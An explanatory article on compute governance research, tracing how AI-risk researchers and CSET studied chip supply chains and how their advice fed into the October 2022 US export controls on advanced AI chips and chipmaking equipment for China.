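# Compute governance research and the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

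## What is compute governance, and why did people worried about AI turn to chips?

Compute governance is the practice of steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute, the processing power that specialised chips provide for training and running AI systems. The idea took shape in the late 2010s, partly among researchers who studied the long-term risks of AI. Its most contested real-world case began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them. By then, researchers worried about AI risk had studied the chip supply chain for several years, and some had gone to work in government.

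### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes many small calculations that can run at the same time. GPUs also suit neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, because these rely on a very large number of identical matrix multiplications (Hwang, 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). A GPU spreads the multiplications over many cores, while an ordinary processor has only a few, more powerful ones.

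Making a chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), and the process crosses many borders. It starts with design. Engineers at firms such as Nvidia and AMD, both in Santa Clara, California, lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from American companies. The firms also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, some from Arm in Britain. Nvidia had 72.8% of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, by Hwang's figures, and AMD had the rest. Neither firm manufactures its own chips.

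The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. An advanced fab can cost $20 billion, and few companies can afford one. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held 59% of the market for contract chipmaking in 2016, and SMIC, in mainland China, held 6%. The United States had 42% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1980 and, by Khan's count, 10% by about 2020. At that point no contract manufacturer in the United States made state-of-the-art chips, so Nvidia and AMD depended on factories abroad.

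A fab needs chipmaking equipment, above all lithography tools, which project a pattern from a plate (the photomask) onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals (the photoresist). Other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of tools that use extreme ultraviolet light, while ASML and Japan's Nikon make most of the previous generation. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and Japan's Tokyo Electron make much of the remaining equipment. Japanese companies lead in photoresists and silicon wafers, and South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

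China bought many chips but made few of the most advanced ones. It accounted for 57% of world consumption in 2014, Hwang reports, and had about 6% of the most advanced fabs in 2015. The industry names each generation of chipmaking technology, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. When Khan wrote, Chinese fabs were producing small quantities at 14 nm while the leaders had reached 5 nm, a gap of three generations and about six years. To narrow the gap, Chinese fabs had to buy foreign machines, materials and design software. Writers on chip policy call such inputs chokepoints because advanced chips require them and only a few firms or countries supply them.

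### What an export control is

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial technology with possible military uses. Its Commerce Control List sorts controlled products by their technical characteristics. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how the list classifies the product and where it is going. Officials may weigh each application on its merits, or they may announce in advance that they will presume denial, which in practice comes close to a ban.

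Such rules applied to fast computers long before anyone spoke of compute governance. Under the system Hwang described in 2018, the Commerce Department sorted countries into tiers, and for some of them it reviewed the sale of any computer above a set performance level.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and exporters need a licence to send them even goods that could go to other buyers without one. In 2015, seven years before the October 2022 rule, the Obama administration used the list to stop sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites connected with Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

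TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so US controls that covered only goods leaving American soil would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Because TSMC's fabs use American machines and software, the US government can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Chinese company buys. BIS used the rule this way in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A licence requirement has little effect if the buyer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the rule's reach, so people who design export controls look for chokepoints.

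### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers work with three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. For a long time, most writers on AI policy mentioned compute only in passing, as something that had become cheap enough to make the other two useful. Then developers began using much more of it. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet became the first entry in a yearly image-recognition contest to get its error rate below 25%. OpenAI found that between that year and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about elevenfold each year, as reported in VentureBeat's *Computing power is shaping the future of AI*. Developers who wanted to stay at the front therefore needed a large and growing number of chips.

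*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) later gave the fullest explanation of why governments can use compute to govern AI. It points to four properties of compute.

- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre with a heavy demand for electricity, and a site like that is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, and a chip that sits in one data centre is not available in another. A dataset, an algorithm or a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost.
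- **Quantifiability.** Chips have known speeds, so an inspector who can count them can work out the most that their owner could do with them. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can carry out at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days.
- **Concentrated supply.** A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, so a government that wants to act on the whole market has few doors to knock on.

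Control over compute could be used to see who is building what, to direct resources towards some projects and away from others, or to enforce a prohibition. Denying chips to a rival country is one use among many, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable.

They also describe weaknesses in this reasoning. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may never need much compute. Restrictions give buyers a motive to smuggle chips or build their own chip industry. Whoever controls the chips also gains power that they may abuse. Hwang had warned in 2018 that the leverage might not last, because research on learning from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute. He added that worry about access to hardware might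 push researchers to develop such methods sooner.

### The early texts

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked whether AI developers should publish their code and methods. His answer depended partly on whose welfare counts. For someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today, the risk that advanced AI brings a permanent catastrophe matters most, and a few years' delay in its benefits matters little. This reasoning is close to what people now call longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and it motivated some of the researchers and funders who turned to chips.

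Bostrom argued that openness would make the race closer, because if every developer had the same algorithms, only compute and data would separate them. If making a powerful system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise complete, a team in a close race that stops to do that work may lose first place to a less careful one. A team or coalition with a sizeable lead in technology or computing power could pause, or run a safer system that performs less well, without falling behind. But Bostrom also thought a large lead would make it easier for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

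He discussed control of hardware only briefly. He wrote that computing power was "somewhat possible for governments to control" but also spread fairly widely around the world. He was thinking of who owns computers, while later writers relied on the concentration among the firms that make the chips. He listed the Chinese company Baidu beside Google, Facebook and Microsoft as a developer whose researchers published their work, and did not single out any country.

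Other members of the institute treated advanced AI as a problem for governments. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) tried to work out what policy should aim for if machines surpassed human intelligence. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the field, from the Future of Humanity Institute, covers dangers ranging from lost jobs to strategic instability, including a race in which competitors sacrifice safety. Several of the people who wrote the 2024 paper on compute worked at the group's successor, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

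Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) made the first concrete proposal in this literature to monitor computing hardware, in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report was mainly about what criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might do with AI. The researchers doubted that limits on the spread of code would fully work, because a determined and well-funded actor could steal it. They therefore proposed monitoring the inputs to AI, much as fissile material and chemical plants are monitored, and named computing hardware as the obvious candidate. A public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources could show who was likely to have which capabilities. It would also be a first step towards stronger measures, such as enforceable limits on how owners use their hardware. Elsewhere in the report, they asked whether manufacturers could build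 chips that restrict access or help with audits.

One of the founding texts of compute governance raised all of this as questions for research, including whether a public count of computing power would encourage a wasteful race to have the most. The fear that the October 2022 controls would make a race worse therefore had a precedent four years earlier.

Hwang's paper followed a month later, in March 2018. Hwang, who was at the MIT Media Lab, wrote more about surveillance, unemployment and market power than about catastrophe. He was also the one who looked closely at chip factories. Because chip production is more centralised than software or data and easier to monitor, he called hardware "one tangible point of control" and named export controls and trade policy among the tools that governments would use. He expected the United States and China to compete over AI, largely by competing over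 the supply of computing power. The Chinese government had identified its lack of high-end chips as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, and American reviewers were already blocking Chinese purchases of chip companies.

### The founding of CSET

In early 2019 the subject gained a research center in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He said in Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counted advanced AI among the possible causes of a global catastrophe and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, funded the center with $55 million over five years.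 Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

Open Philanthropy explained why it funded CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It argued that if AI kept advancing quickly, governments would come under pressure to act, and much would depend on the quality of the advice they received. It thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races and could make both more likely if pursued single-mindedly. It hoped CSET would correct this, but it also worried that the new centre might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

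Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million. CSET reported more than $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025, with Open Philanthropy as the main source. It also reported that former staff were already working at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy named no target country for this work. CSET's goals included tracking key technologies around the world, with a particular focus on "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". Its first appointments suggest that this meant China. William Hannas had been the primary analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, and Helen Toner had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

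People still disagree about when compute governance began to focus mainly on China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a critic of the controls, puts the shift, from misuse of AI in general to China, in 2021 and 2022. That is probably too late. Bostrom and the *Malicious Use* group wrote about AI developers and misusers of every kind, but Hwang described a contest with China over chips in 2018. By January 2021, Khan was arguing in a CSET brief that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Among the researchers closest to AI risk, the shift therefore happened mostly between CSET's founding in 2019 and that brief.

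## What did the research on chip supply chains recommend before October 2022?

CSET first gave advice on chips on 10 January 2019, seven weeks before Open Philanthropy announced the grant that founded it. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on which emerging technologies it should control, and Matheny replied for the centre. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) recommended controlling the equipment that makes AI chips, but not the chips themselves or most AI software. CSET kept to that preference in nearly everything it published on the subject before October 2022.

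### Equipment before chips

Matheny wrote that software is easy to steal and hard to define in law, and that limits on sharing it would drive researchers away from the United States. Controls on chips would give other countries a reason to build their own chip industries. Equipment looked more promising because the machines are large, fragile and expensive (a new lithography tool cost about $120 million). Firms in the United States (47%), Japan (30%) and the Netherlands (17%) sold almost all chipmaking equipment.

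His evidence against chip controls was the Obama administration's ban on processor sales to Chinese supercomputing sites. Once they could no longer buy Intel's Xeon chips, Chinese engineers built the Sunway TaihuLight with processors designed in China. It became the fastest computer in the world and held the title for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chip designers gained the money and the experience. (Matheny dates the ban to 2016, but it came in 2015, and the TaihuLight took first place in June 2016.)

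Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same account a year later but added that the Chinese processors may have come from a fab that used imported equipment. On that reading, the ban failed because the United States withheld the chips while still selling the equipment to make them. Flynn, also at CSET, concluded that broad controls on AI chips could work only if strict controls on equipment came first. Until then, he wanted chip controls limited to particular uses and buyers.

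Matheny and Flynn also pointed out that some equipment controls already existed and had not led China to build substitutes. This is weak evidence because, as Flynn acknowledged, officials usually granted licences for equipment a generation or two behind the frontier, so Chinese fabs could still buy much of what they needed. Nobody had yet seen how China would respond to a strict control.

Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow, told senators in July 2019 that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms (Buchanan 2019, *Export Control Reform Implementation*), much as Sastry and colleagues argued later. He was more open to chip controls than Matheny, because he thought controls might cover AI hardware itself as well as the machines that make it. He insisted that any such controls would need allies, because much of the engineering expertise lies outside the United States. Buchanan (2020),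 in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, called computing power, data and algorithms the "AI triad" and offered them as a framework for national security policy in general.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Khan and Flynn developed the preference for equipment controls into a full strategy in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. CSET published the paper with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in April 2020.

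The research first explained why access to advanced chips matters. Smaller transistors make chips faster and cheaper to run, so large-scale computing for uses such as AI, surveillance, code-breaking, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles requires chips at or near the frontier. As of 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned the capacity to work at 180 nm or finer, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had or planned it at 5 nm. Because the market supports so few leading fabs, a subsidised Chinese fab that reached the frontier would probably displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean one.

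China was trying to build up its chipmaking with imported machines. Khan and Flynn used an estimate that equipment makes up as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, though they noted that the US industry association puts it at 57% of a fab's capital expenses. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the equipment market. Chinese firms made about 2% of the world's equipment, covering only a few of the dozens of types that a fab needs. The Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, but of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund, 65% went to fabs, which could not run without foreign suppliers, and only 8% went to equipment and materials.

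Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the three governments to refuse licences for the equipment, starting with lithography tools for chips at 45 nm and finer. Those tools include extreme ultraviolet machines and the previous generation, argon fluoride immersion machines. The Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, but that decision did not cover immersion machines, which can make chips down to 7 nm without extreme ultraviolet machines.

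In this argument, the equipment makers would lose little in the long run. The world needs a certain number of chips wherever they are made, so fabs not built in China would be built elsewhere and need the same machines. Khan and Flynn quoted ASML's chief executive as saying that if the company could not ship to one country, it would ship to another.

Khan and Flynn argued that without advanced fabs, China would have to import advanced chips, and the countries that made them could decide which Chinese buyers got them and for what uses. They recommended that these countries refuse to sell to China's military and surveillance agencies but keep selling to everyone else. They warned that if ordinary customers were cut off too, those customers would turn to Chinese fabs and help them grow.

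### From 15.2% to 10.6%

Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would reduce Chinese firms' share of the world's fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. The quality-adjusted share would fall from 3% to 0.2%, which they said would end China's hopes of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

The unadjusted figure counts the silicon wafers that fabs can process in a month, and the adjusted figure counts the transistors on those wafers. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors on a wafer as the one before, so a wafer at 5 nm counts for about twice as much as a wafer at 7 nm. China's share falls by 30% when measured in wafers and by 93% when measured in transistors, because most Chinese fabs made chips at older nodes and a few newer fabs accounted for nearly all the transistors.

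To get these numbers, Khan and Flynn took an industry list of the world's fabs from May 2019 and removed all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below. The list included production that companies had planned but not begun, and it did not show how each fab divided its output among nodes, so they assumed that every fab produced only at its most advanced node. They left out foreign-owned fabs in China. If those fabs were included and exempted from the controls, China's share would fall from 22.6% to 18.0%, or from 6.1% to 3.3% after the quality adjustment. An exemption for foreign owners would preserve over half of the advanced production in China.

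Chinese fabs already owned imported machines, which a ban on new sales would not remove. Khan and Flynn's most important assumption was that these fabs would eventually face closure because foreign suppliers would stop servicing the machines and Chinese engineers could not maintain them over the long term. They cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the United States put under strict controls in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff, and the company halted operations at its new $6 billion factory. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing its equipment when the suppliers' staff left, and a fab with years of experience might cope better.

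Khan was more cautious nine months later. He expected the controls to freeze China's advanced capacity, but thought it more speculative that the capacity would decline for lack of repairs, and noted that Chinese fabs were stockpiling equipment. If the fabs could keep their machines running, the controls would stop growth but leave the share well above 0.2%. Neither text gives a date by which the capacity would be gone, so the estimate describes an end state and does not by itself show how much time the controls would gain.

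### Three goals in order

In his January 2021 brief, Khan turned the strategy into a decision tree for officials. He recommended that governments first try to slow the construction of Chinese fabs. If that failed or proved politically impossible, they should try to slow the improvement of Chinese chip design. If either effort kept China dependent on foreign suppliers, they should control who in China could buy advanced chips. Khan later joined the Biden administration, as did Matheny and Buchanan.

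Khan's proposed controls for slowing fab construction in China depended on which allies took part. If the Netherlands and Japan joined, Khan thought controls on lithography tools alone could be enough. Each lithography tool suits a particular range of nodes, so officials can target specific nodes, and a fab that cannot get the tool has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. If the Netherlands refused, the United States and Japan could lead controls on etching, inspection and other equipment. Khan expected these controls to be harder to write and effective for less time, since Chinese firms were making better progress on that equipment. If every supplier country joined, they could control all types of chipmaking equipment. American firms would then share the cost, which might help persuade the Dutch and the Japanese, and China would have to replace many kinds of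 machine at once.

Governments could add controls on photomasks and photoresists. Fabs use up photoresist continually, so a cutoff would hurt them sooner than a ban on new machines. The United States could also stop its software companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Nobody can prepare a chip for production at a fab without design software matched to that fab, and American firms held 96% of the design software market.

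Restricting Chinese chip designers was the fallback, but Khan was wary of it because software is easy to pirate and American firms would lose revenue. If the restrictions on designers worked but the effort against fabs failed, governments would also have to withhold chip designs from the fabs China had built.

Khan preferred to control chips through an agreement among the countries with advanced fabs, which were the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States could act without an agreement by using the foreign direct product rule, which had already worked against Huawei. But Khan wanted officials to save the rule for major risks, or use it as a bargaining tool, because it imposes American rules on allies. He also pointed out that a Chinese company could get around any chip control by setting up a shell company in the United States and renting computing power over the internet,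 so he suggested that cloud providers vet their largest customers.

### Where to draw the line

A control on equipment needs a threshold. If governments set it at 28 nm, they block exports of machines that make chips at 28 nm and finer, and Chinese fabs can keep expanding at coarser nodes. Khan compared four thresholds.

| | 45 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips China could still freely make, compared with 5 nm chips | 25 times | 13 times | 5 times | Less than 2 times |
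| Chinese spending on the affected equipment, as projected for 2021 | $9.6 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 |
| Existing Chinese capacity in the controlled range | Significant | Small | Minimal | None |
| How well Khan expected the control to work | Moderately, in the near term | Very well, at least in the near term | Very well, in the medium or long term | Very well in the long term, but perhaps with too little effect |

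The cost multiples come from an earlier CSET study of AI chips. Khan and Flynn's chart from that study includes the cost of making a chip and of running it for three years, so much of the extra cost of using old chips is electricity.

Chinese fabs already had a lot of equipment for the 45 nm node and would have kept making those chips, so a 45 nm threshold is less powerful than it looks in the first row. A 5 nm threshold would cost equipment makers nothing but change little, because no Chinese fab could buy or use such tools anyway. Khan judged 28 nm or 16 nm more sustainable, although he and Flynn had proposed the stricter 45 nm threshold in 2020. He kept 5 nm as a fallback in case China learned to make most other equipment itself.

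These penalties also explain how dependence was supposed to work. A Chinese company that can make chips at five times the cost will still prefer to import them as long as someone will sell them. Once nobody will, only the expensive domestic chips are available, and the fabs that make them have a guaranteed market.

### Joint controls and open sales

Khan's most important condition for the plan was that countries should control an item only if all its producers do so together and China cannot make it. If the United States acted alone, Chinese buyers would turn to its competitors, as satellite buyers had done after earlier American restrictions. The existing forum for joint export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members including Russia, and Khan expected agreement there to be slow. He proposed a new group of seven: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan,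 Germany and the United Kingdom.

Khan also estimated what it would cost governments to win the companies' support, and suggested paying them that amount in research funding. Chinese fabs were due to spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, about $12.5 billion of it with American, Japanese and Dutch firms. At a gross margin of 45%, those firms would make $5.6 billion a year in gross profit from the sales. Khan assumed that their revenue would stay depressed for two years, until new fabs opened elsewhere, so they would lose $11.2 billion in total if the controls covered every fab in China. They would lose $6.3 billion with a threshold of 28 nm, and about $920 million with one of 16 nm. The two-year figure depends on the earlier argument that demand would move to other countries.

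Another condition was that sales of chips for peaceful commercial use continue. Khan would have refused chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military. For everyone else, he wanted exports "broadly permitted". American chipmakers relied on the Chinese market, and he thought broad controls could severely and irreparably harm the US industry. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. If the exports stopped, some of that private money would go to Chinese chipmakers.

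Continued sales also made China's dependence useful. Khan and Flynn wanted leverage over how the Chinese government used advanced chips and, more broadly, over its conduct on human rights and regional stability. A supplier has that leverage only while the customer still has a supply to lose. Khan even treated the equipment controls as partly negotiable, saying the United States could offer to drop the stricter versions if China ended its subsidies.

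These texts do not fully resolve a tension in the plan. The more openly one country tries to keep another dependent, the more reason the other has to become self-sufficient. Khan and Flynn argued that China already wanted to make its own chips and would fail for lack of equipment. Building that equipment would take experienced engineers and know-how that subsidies could not quickly buy. The plan's success therefore depended on how long China would need to build the equipment itself.

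### What China might do in return

Khan expected three kinds of response: retaliation with raw materials, a harder push for self-sufficiency, and pressure on foreign companies.

China supplied 80% of American imports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers use in some materials and processes. It also supplied half of American imports of gallium, which goes into specialised chips for defence and space. Khan considered the gallium risk moderate, because most chips use silicon and producers elsewhere could expand. When China briefly restricted rare earth exports in 2010, other countries opened mines, and China's share of world production fell from 97% to 71% by 2018. Processing was a more serious weakness, since China refined virtually all rare earths, including those mined in the United States.

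To become self-sufficient, China could raise its subsidies, recruit more engineers from leading firms and hack more aggressively. CSET estimated that it would need at least a decade to produce extreme ultraviolet machines good enough for commercial use, and might never manage it. The leading Chinese lithography company had reportedly developed a tool for 90 nm and planned one for 28 nm, but no fab was using its tools for mass production. Khan admitted that a surprise was possible. (How these forecasts have fared is a matter for a later section.)

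China could also punish foreign companies. In 2020 it created a list of "unreliable" foreign firms, and in January 2021 it gave Chinese companies a way to seek damages from businesses that obeyed foreign sanctions. Khan thought drastic steps unlikely because they would drive away companies whose know-how China needed. He advised keeping the controls narrow, especially on finished chips, and avoiding any that served only economic competition.

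### Arms races and safe development

Most of Khan's brief deals with national security and human rights, but he also wrote about the dangers that worried AI risk researchers. He listed starting arms races among the harms China might cause if it could make its own advanced chips, and wrote that denying chips to the Chinese military while selling them to civilians would "preempt arms races".

The clearest link to compute governance is Khan's one-page proposal on AI chips. Khan wanted exporters to report who in "countries of concern" bought the powerful chips used in data centres, and how many. Governments could then deny chips only to buyers who developed AI for military purposes, or so unsafely that they might set off a "race to the bottom" on safety. This resembles the database of computing resources that the *Malicious Use* group had proposed in 2018, although Khan's proposal applied only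 to certain countries. Two months later, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which Khan co-wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, reviewed the US government's tools for shaping AI.

These passages describe controls as a way to prevent the race. Khan foresaw that China might retaliate or speed up the development of its chip industry, but he did not discuss whether controls could make Chinese AI developers rush and take less care. He also did not explain how an American lead in chips or models would make American companies build AI more safely. Critics and defenders of the October 2022 rule later argued about both questions.

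### From research to official advice

CSET's ideas reached Congress in September 2020, when Matheny (2020), in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, told the House Budget Committee that the United States should enforce multilateral controls on the equipment used to make advanced chips. He cited Khan and Flynn. The recommendation was a small part of his testimony, which dealt more with immigration, research funding and the economic benefits of AI. He also warned that imitating China was not a winning strategy.

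Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The commission published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommends that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports to China of extreme ultraviolet and immersion lithography tools, which it says can make chips at 16 nm and finer. It opposes sweeping controls on general-use chips because they would damage the American chip industry. For high-end AI chips, it proposes only that sellers keep records, report sales to China, and certify that buyers will not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

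In the same chapter, the commission stated the goal of staying "two generations ahead of China" in the design and manufacture of advanced chips. It did not say how large a lead in AI models would follow. The goal was modest for manufacturing because, by Khan's count, Chinese fabs were already three generations behind, so the United States would only have to keep most of its existing lead. It was more ambitious for design, because Chinese engineers could already design chips at 7 nm, one generation behind the leaders.

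NSCAI was more direct than CSET about why it wanted export controls. Its chapter summary, *Technology Protection*, recommends using them both to slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies and to deny them particular goods. But it warns that the departments in charge lacked the technical staff to design such controls well.

In 2022, while Congress was still debating subsidies for American fabs, CSET again called for working with allies. *Preserving the Chokepoints* advised against unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and recommended a new multilateral regime. Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, did half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and an ordinary US control would not usually stop it from shipping equipment from there to China. The foreign direct product rule could close that gap for a while, but over the long run it would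 encourage companies to design American technology out of their products.

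## What did the October 2022 rule restrict, and how did it work?

The October 2022 rule requires a US licence for most of the ways a Chinese company could get advanced AI chips. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers finished chips, chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, chipmaking machines for Chinese fabs, Americans who help those fabs, and the parts Chinese firms would need to build their own machines.

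The US government at first restricted only chips. On 1 September 2022 it became public that the Commerce Department had written to Nvidia and AMD to block sales of their best AI chips to China. Critics replied that the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, much as CSET had warned in 2019. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts this objection, but only for a ban on chips by itself. It argues that the other parts of the October rule exist to stop Chinese firms from designing and making replacements.

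### The chip threshold

BIS added a new entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, to the Commerce Control List. A chip falls under it if it scores at least 4,800 for arithmetic and can also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The arithmetic score is a simple product:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so whether a chip exceeded a limit on operations alone would depend on which figure the manufacturer advertised. Multiplying by the bit length solves this problem. Nvidia's specifications for the A100, its main data-centre chip of 2020, list 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. The score is 4,992 in all three cases, 4% above the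 limit.

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. BIS does not count these higher speeds. If it did, the A100 would score 9,984.

The data-transfer test separates data-centre chips from other chips. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. A chip in a games console can be just as good at arithmetic but rarely needs to exchange data with other processors. CSIS explains that BIS wanted to restrict chips built for networking and leave the others on sale. The A100 can exchange up to 600 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's data sheet, which is exactly the limit.

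Anyone who wants to send a chip above both limits to China needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default. This requirement applies to every buyer in the country, including American companies with data centres there. It also covers computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip; otherwise, a buyer could import the chip inside a server.

Earlier controls named particular buyers, an approach that CSIS argues failed. After the 2015 ban on processor sales to Chinese supercomputing sites, the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, kept building leading supercomputers with banned Intel chips bought through shell companies. Such evasion is a reason to stop sales to the whole country, although Matheny's worry about Chinese substitutes weighed against doing so. BIS stopped the sales and also tried to keep China from producing substitutes.

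### Weaker chips in large numbers

A chip threshold does not stop anyone from buying thousands of chips just below it. The rule therefore also requires a licence for less powerful chips and computers if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Racks six and a half feet high would fill that volume if they covered about 6,400 square feet of floor.

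An A100 can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so about 5,130 of them would reach the limit. The same number of chips that calculate as fast but have slower connections would also reach it, even though exporting one of those chips for ordinary use doesn't require a licence. The licence requirement also covers parts, maintenance and repair.

This control is harder to enforce than the chip threshold because an exporter can look up a chip's performance but has to find out what a customer plans to build. The definition also depends on how tightly the owner packs the machines, so the same computing power spread over a larger building might not count.

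BIS set stricter rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the military university that had bought Intel's chips, several chip designers, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Foreign factories that use the listed American technology now need a licence to supply these organisations with any chip, however slow.

### Chips from foreign fabs

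BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule to cover Chinese buyers who are not on the list. It requires a US licence for a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits, is going to China, and comes directly from certain American software or technology, or from a plant that depends on such technology for a major component. Without this rule, a non-American company could in principle have designed a chip like the A100 and had TSMC make it for these buyers.

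The rule also affects Chinese chip designers. Previously, a Chinese company could design an AI chip with American software and pay TSMC to make it. Now TSMC needs a licence to ship the finished chip to China if the chip exceeds the limits. The Chinese company also needs a licence to send the production design abroad if it used controlled American software to create the design. CSIS points out that using pirated software does not help, because every advanced fab uses American machines and would risk losing access to them if it took the order.

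A Chinese company can still have slower chips made abroad, unless it is one of the 28 listed entities. It has to find a fab in China to make chips above the limits.

### Machines for Chinese fabs

BIS listed some of the most advanced types of chipmaking machines and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. It also required a licence to send any product under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, to fabs in China above certain technical levels.

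| Type of chip | What it does | The fab is covered if it makes chips |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Carries out calculations | at 16 or 14 nm or finer, or with transistors that are not flat |
| DRAM | Holds data that a processor is using | with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| NAND | Keeps data when the power is off | with 128 or more layers of memory cells |

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's pattern. Transistors that are not flat rise above the silicon in fins or other shapes, which gives better control over the current. Chipmakers generally adopted them at 16 or 14 nm, so the transistor test covers a fab that uses them even if its owner labels the node as less advanced.

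The list and the fab levels cover different sales. A fab that makes only 28 nm chips can still buy American equipment that is not on the list, but it can buy a listed machine, which might help it move to a finer node, only under a licence. A fab that already makes 14 nm chips needs a licensed sale even for an old inspection tool. An exporter that does not know what a fab makes also needs a licence to sell it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology, so the exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

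CSIS considers the treatment of existing fabs the sharpest break with earlier policy. American officials had long tried to keep China about two generations behind. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had only just reached mass production at 14 nm, eight years after Intel. The new controls threatened to shut down that line. They also threatened the best factories of YMTC, a Chinese NAND chipmaker that Apple had been considering as a supplier.

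The US government reviews licence applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Applications for all other fabs in China face a presumption of denial.

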